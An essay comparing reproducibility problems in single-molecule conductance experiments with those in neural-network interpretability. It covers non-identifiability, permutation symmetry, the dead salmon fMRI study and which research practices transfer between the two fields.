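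However, the formula assumes that there is one value to estimate. If one laboratory measured single molecules and another measured pairs, the mean of their results would describe neither. In interpretability, this assumption holds when findings differ because of sampling noise or estimation error, which more data or a better approximation reduces. It fails when several different answers are equally correct.

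### What survives a change of coupling

For alkanes, different laboratories get similar values of the decay constant β, even though their conductance values differ by up to a hundredfold. *Advances and challenges* gives three conditions for such a trend across a series of molecules to be reliable. Experimenters must use the same procedure for every molecule, the core of the molecule must dominate its conductance, and the feature they vary must not change how the molecule attaches.

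A qualitative feature can survive too. The same review describes a junction containing a molecule whose unpaired electron produces a small conductance peak at zero voltage. When the experimenters stretched the junction by half a nanometre, the background conductance fell tenfold, but the peak's width did not change.

The nearest counterpart to β in interpretability is the subspace that sparse autoencoders recover when trained from different seeds. Neither quantity is affected by what varies, because a constant factor cancels out of β and mixing a dictionary's directions invertibly doesn't change their span.

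Joshi and colleagues show why an ordinary autoencoder can't tell such mixtures apart. If an encoder r and a decoder q reconstruct an activation h as q(r(h)), then for any invertible transformation a,

q(a(a⁻¹(r(h)))) = q(r(h))

The encoder a⁻¹∘r and the decoder q∘a therefore do exactly as well as the original pair. A sparsity penalty rules out many of these alternatives, but not always all.

The two fields match best on this premise, but what reproduces may not be what people need. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right subspace for a concept, while editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual features. They treat the exact requirements as an open question. If their suggestion is right, reproducible subspaces are enough for some forms of steering but not for editing.

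### Hidden atoms and readable weights

Chemists mostly can't see the atoms in a junction, and they can't remake it once it breaks. Interpretability researchers have an advantage, because they can read every weight and activation of a network they have a copy of, and can run it again on the same input. They can, for example, apply two methods to each of two networks. If each method gives stable results on each network but different results between the two, the networks probably differ in something that both methods detect.

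Researchers can also check what a network would have done if its activations had been different. Joshi and colleagues regard claims about what would have happened in a single case as largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic when the claim concerns specified activations. To find out whether a certain change would have made a model refuse a prompt, a researcher can make the change and rerun the prompt. Claims about concepts are harder to check. To test what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised the request as harmful, a researcher must first know which activations make up that recognition.

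Being able to read a model's weights makes some of the chemists' remedies unnecessary, though it doesn't weaken the general case for them. Chemists average over contacts partly because they can't choose which contact they get, whereas an interpretability researcher can often vary one setting at a time and observe the effect.

### Identical molecules and different networks

When measurements of benzenedithiol disagree, chemists can rule out a difference between the molecules they started with, because those molecules are chemically identical. Networks trained with different seeds are not identical, so when findings from them disagree, interpretability researchers can't rule out a difference between the networks themselves.

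One objection is that a break-junction experiment measures the whole junction rather than the molecule, and no two junctions are identical. There is good evidence for this. Xu and Tao found that the conductance of alkanedithiols depended on voltage in a distinctly non-linear way, while the measurements of Haiss's group were linear up to 1 volt. *Advances and challenges* calls this perhaps the most conspicuous sign that the two experiments were probing different objects. The dispute over what was in the benzenedithiol gap also supports the objection.

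The objection repairs the comparison, but only by changing what corresponds to what.

| Molecular experiment | Original pairing | Revised pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule | Trained network | Architecture and training data |
| Arrangement of contact atoms | Method and its settings | Training seed |
| Whole junction | Network together with method | Trained network |
| Current meter | No separate counterpart | Method |

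The revised pairing suits questions about retraining because the same type of object varies in both fields. But it no longer explains why two methods give different results for the same network, which was the purpose of the original pairing. A single argument can't use both pairings, because the contact would have to stand for the method in one step and the training seed in the next.

Averaging over repeats is also only a partial fix for interpretability. Every benzenedithiol junction that formed as intended contains the same molecule, so an average over such junctions describes how that molecule conducts in typical contacts. Retrained networks share a training recipe, so their average describes what the recipe tends to produce. That average doesn't help someone auditing one network, just as an average over junctions doesn't help an engineer whose circuit depends on a single junction.

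### A missing fact or several right answers

Chemists are unsure which explanation of a junction is right because they are missing a fact about it. If a microscope showed a sulfur atom bridging two gold atoms, they would know that the bridge explanation was right for that junction and the others were wrong. In interpretability, some uncertainty remains even when every fact about the network is known.

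A network may have two pathways, P and Q, that can each produce the right output alone. Removing either one changes nothing because the other takes over, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Even a researcher who knows all this can't say which pathway is "the" circuit, because both answers are correct.

Méloux and colleagues propose a way to make such questions precise. A researcher specifies a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations and a measure D of error. The score of an explanation e is its average error,

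L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

where q(C) is the network's actual answer to question q and S_e(q) is the answer that e predicts. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest score, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore.

In the example, the explanation with P alone and the one with Q alone do equally well if the questions concern only normal outputs. Questions about removing each pathway separate them from the correct explanation. The explanation with P alone wrongly predicts that removing P will stop the behaviour, and the one with Q alone wrongly predicts the same for Q. Only an explanation with both pathways predicts every result correctly. The network is the same throughout, so identifiability depends on the questions as well as on the network. The 85 perfect circuits for XOR were also indistinguishable because they were tested only on whether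 they gave the right answers.

Identifiability matters in practice because explanations that fit the same evidence equally well can fail on different prompts. If a new kind of prompt disables Q, the circuit with P alone will still work and the circuit with Q alone won't. According to Joshi and colleagues, a causal claim generalises only if the evidence excludes explanations that fit the old cases but differ on the new ones. In their example, researchers find activations that predict when a model refuses harmful requests, and replacing those activations changes how often it refuses. Neither result shows that the researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, or that this mechanism will work against a new attack. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

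Some researchers reply that a method only has to succeed on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that such success carries over to other tasks only under the same condition. Their answer is convincing for safety claims about situations that nobody can test in advance, but it matters less for a monitor that developers retest after every update and use only on familiar kinds of input.

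Méloux and colleagues go further and call non-identifiability the common root of interpretability's statistical problems. That claim is too broad, because sampling noise and approximation error also cause such problems. They also acknowledge that identifiability is only a conceptual analogy, because researchers haven't yet stated most interpretability questions as formal statistical tasks.

This difference from chemistry is critical for the proposal to average. If half of the runs return pathway P and half return pathway Q, a rule that keeps only what appears in at least 95 per cent of runs would return an empty circuit, even though either pathway alone is perfect.

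### Swapping hidden units

One kind of non-identifiability is harmless once researchers allow for it. A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b)

where σ acts on each hidden unit separately. Let P now stand for a permutation matrix, which changes the order of the units. Reordering the incoming weights and the outgoing weights to match gives

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b) = f(x)

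because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The new network has different weights but does exactly the same thing. With n hidden units there are n! such orders, which is 6 for three units and more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ for 512. If σ sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, a researcher can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and offset by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the output. The size of a unit's activation is then arbitrary too.

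A junction has a similar symmetry, because exchanging Γ_L and Γ_R in the one-level formula leaves the conductance the same. Chemists can ignore this because they report the conductance. Interpretability researchers often report which unit, head or direction they found, and a swap changes that, so they have to match components before comparing networks, as Bali's group did with attention heads. Matching removes only the harmless differences. Two clock-addition networks that use different frequencies still differ after any reordering of their units.

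Interpretability results can also differ in far more ways than a conductance, which is a single number. A dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions contains about 12.6 million numbers.

### Predictions to check against

Chemists can check their readings against physical calculations and other measurements. *Advances and challenges* describes experiments that trapped a hydrogen molecule between two platinum contacts and found a prominent conductance peak near 1 G0. For a molecule lying in line with the contacts, one calculation gave only 0.2 G0, while at least three others gave values very close to 1 G0. The experimenters also measured how the molecule vibrated, how the vibrations changed with a different isotope of hydrogen or with stretching, and how many channels carried the current. These results settled the question in favour of the in-line arrangement and the higher calculations,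 which agree with experiment to about 10 per cent.

For most molecules the predictions are much rougher, typically within a factor of ten, and sometimes even the trend is wrong. In one series of carbon chains, the measured conductance roughly halved as the chains got longer, while a standard calculation predicted a slight rise. Even a rough prediction can expose a result that is reproducible but badly wrong.

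Interpretability researchers seldom have even a rough prediction to check their findings against. No theory predicts how many edges a grammar circuit in GPT-2 should have, or the angle between two truth probes. Without a prediction, researchers can mistake a stable artefact for a real finding. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map when the network's weights were random, and one of Said's stable directions for Yoruba actually tracked sentence length. Researchers do know the right answer in some cases, such as simulated data with known features or models trained to have a particular quirk. But a method that finds a planted quirk may not work on behaviour that a model acquired in another way.

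### The dead salmon

Brain imaging offers a rival comparison. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels, the small volumes that make up a scan, for activity that rose while the photographs were shown. Sixteen passed a significance threshold of 0.001, and several of those were in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

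At that threshold, chance alone would produce about eight positives. Smoothing makes neighbouring voxels similar, so false positives also tend to cluster. When the group corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a much looser threshold. In the journal article of the same title, Bennett and colleagues note that every major software package for such scans already included a correction. Yet only 74 per cent of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one, and only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had.

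Méloux and colleagues use the salmon study as a warning for interpretability. It shows that an analysis can produce a convincing result when the process it is meant to detect is absent. A laboratory studying benzenedithiol might have the wrong molecules in the gap, but the conductance it measures is real. The salmon study is therefore a better comparison than molecular junctions for probes and feature descriptions that seem to work on random networks. It also suggests the right kind of control, which is to run the same analysis where the effect can't exist.

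The salmon's signal was noise, but a probe on a random network usually picks up real information from the text. The probe will probably succeed again on a new random network, and correcting for the number of tests wouldn't remove the result.

Brain-imaging research other than the salmon study is a closer match for disagreements between methods. Méloux and colleagues cite a study in which different research groups analysed the same brain-imaging dataset to answer the same question and got different results. The differences had to come from the analysis, as they do when several attribution methods score the same prediction. Human brains also differ from one another, as retrained networks do.

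The molecular comparison explains better than the dead salmon how two competent groups can both be right. The groups may have measured different contacts and may still agree on a ratio or a slope, such as β. The dead salmon has no counterpart to β, because no real effect produced the significant voxels. Neither comparison explains the 85 XOR circuits, which are neither false positives nor readings of different objects.

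### Which practices transfer

By Bartha's standard, a practice from molecular electronics is worth trying if the reason it works there could also apply to networks. Keeping a record of every run easily meets that standard. Chemists learned to distrust histograms built from hand-picked traces because selection can create or sharpen a peak. Publishing one circuit out of 20 attempts creates the same problem, whether or not networks resemble molecules. The record should include failed seeds and abandoned settings. If some runs have to be left out, as with pulls that catch no molecule, the researcher should set the rule for excluding them before seeing which runs support the expected result.

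Circuit researchers can also adopt chemistry's practice of reporting distributions, but it needs more care than in chemistry. Méloux's group recommends that circuit studies routinely resample their data and report how stable the result is. Researchers should also state what they varied, because results may differ little across task texts but a lot across wordings or training seeds. And no single histogram can represent a set of circuits. In the example with two pathways, the fact that they never appear together is more informative than how often each appears. Researchers should therefore publish the circuits themselves, or at least which components tend to replace one another.

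Benchmarks are easier to share in interpretability, because any number of groups can download exactly the same weights. But popularity is a poor reason to choose a benchmark. *Advances and challenges* concludes that neither benzenedithiol nor the alkanedithiols were very suitable in hindsight, although both had been standard for years. It proposes OPE3, because its conductance is reproducible, and molecules under a low-temperature microscope, because experimenters can see what they are measuring. The interpretability equivalent of those visible molecules is a network whose algorithm researchers already know. A benchmark should also include models trained from several seeds, as *PolyPythias* does, because researchers could agree perfectly about one copy of GPT-2 small without knowing whether their findings hold for a retrained one.

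Using ratios also works in interpretability if the unwanted factor cancels. Comparing a trained network with a random one, using the same texts and the same type of probe, can remove much of what the text alone contributes. It won't do so reliably if the texts or the probe's settings differ, just as β is unreliable when the procedure changes between molecules. Similarly, the overlap between two subspaces is informative only when compared with the overlap between random subspaces of the same size.

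The hydrogen experiment also suggests checking a finding with different kinds of tests. Its conclusion rested on several measurements that depended on the arrangement of the atoms in different ways, so an error in one was unlikely to appear in all of them. For a circuit, researchers could test whether disabling it removes the behaviour, whether restoring it brings the behaviour back and whether it predicts the model's mistakes on new prompts. Three similar gradient methods would be a weaker check because they could all miss the same edge.
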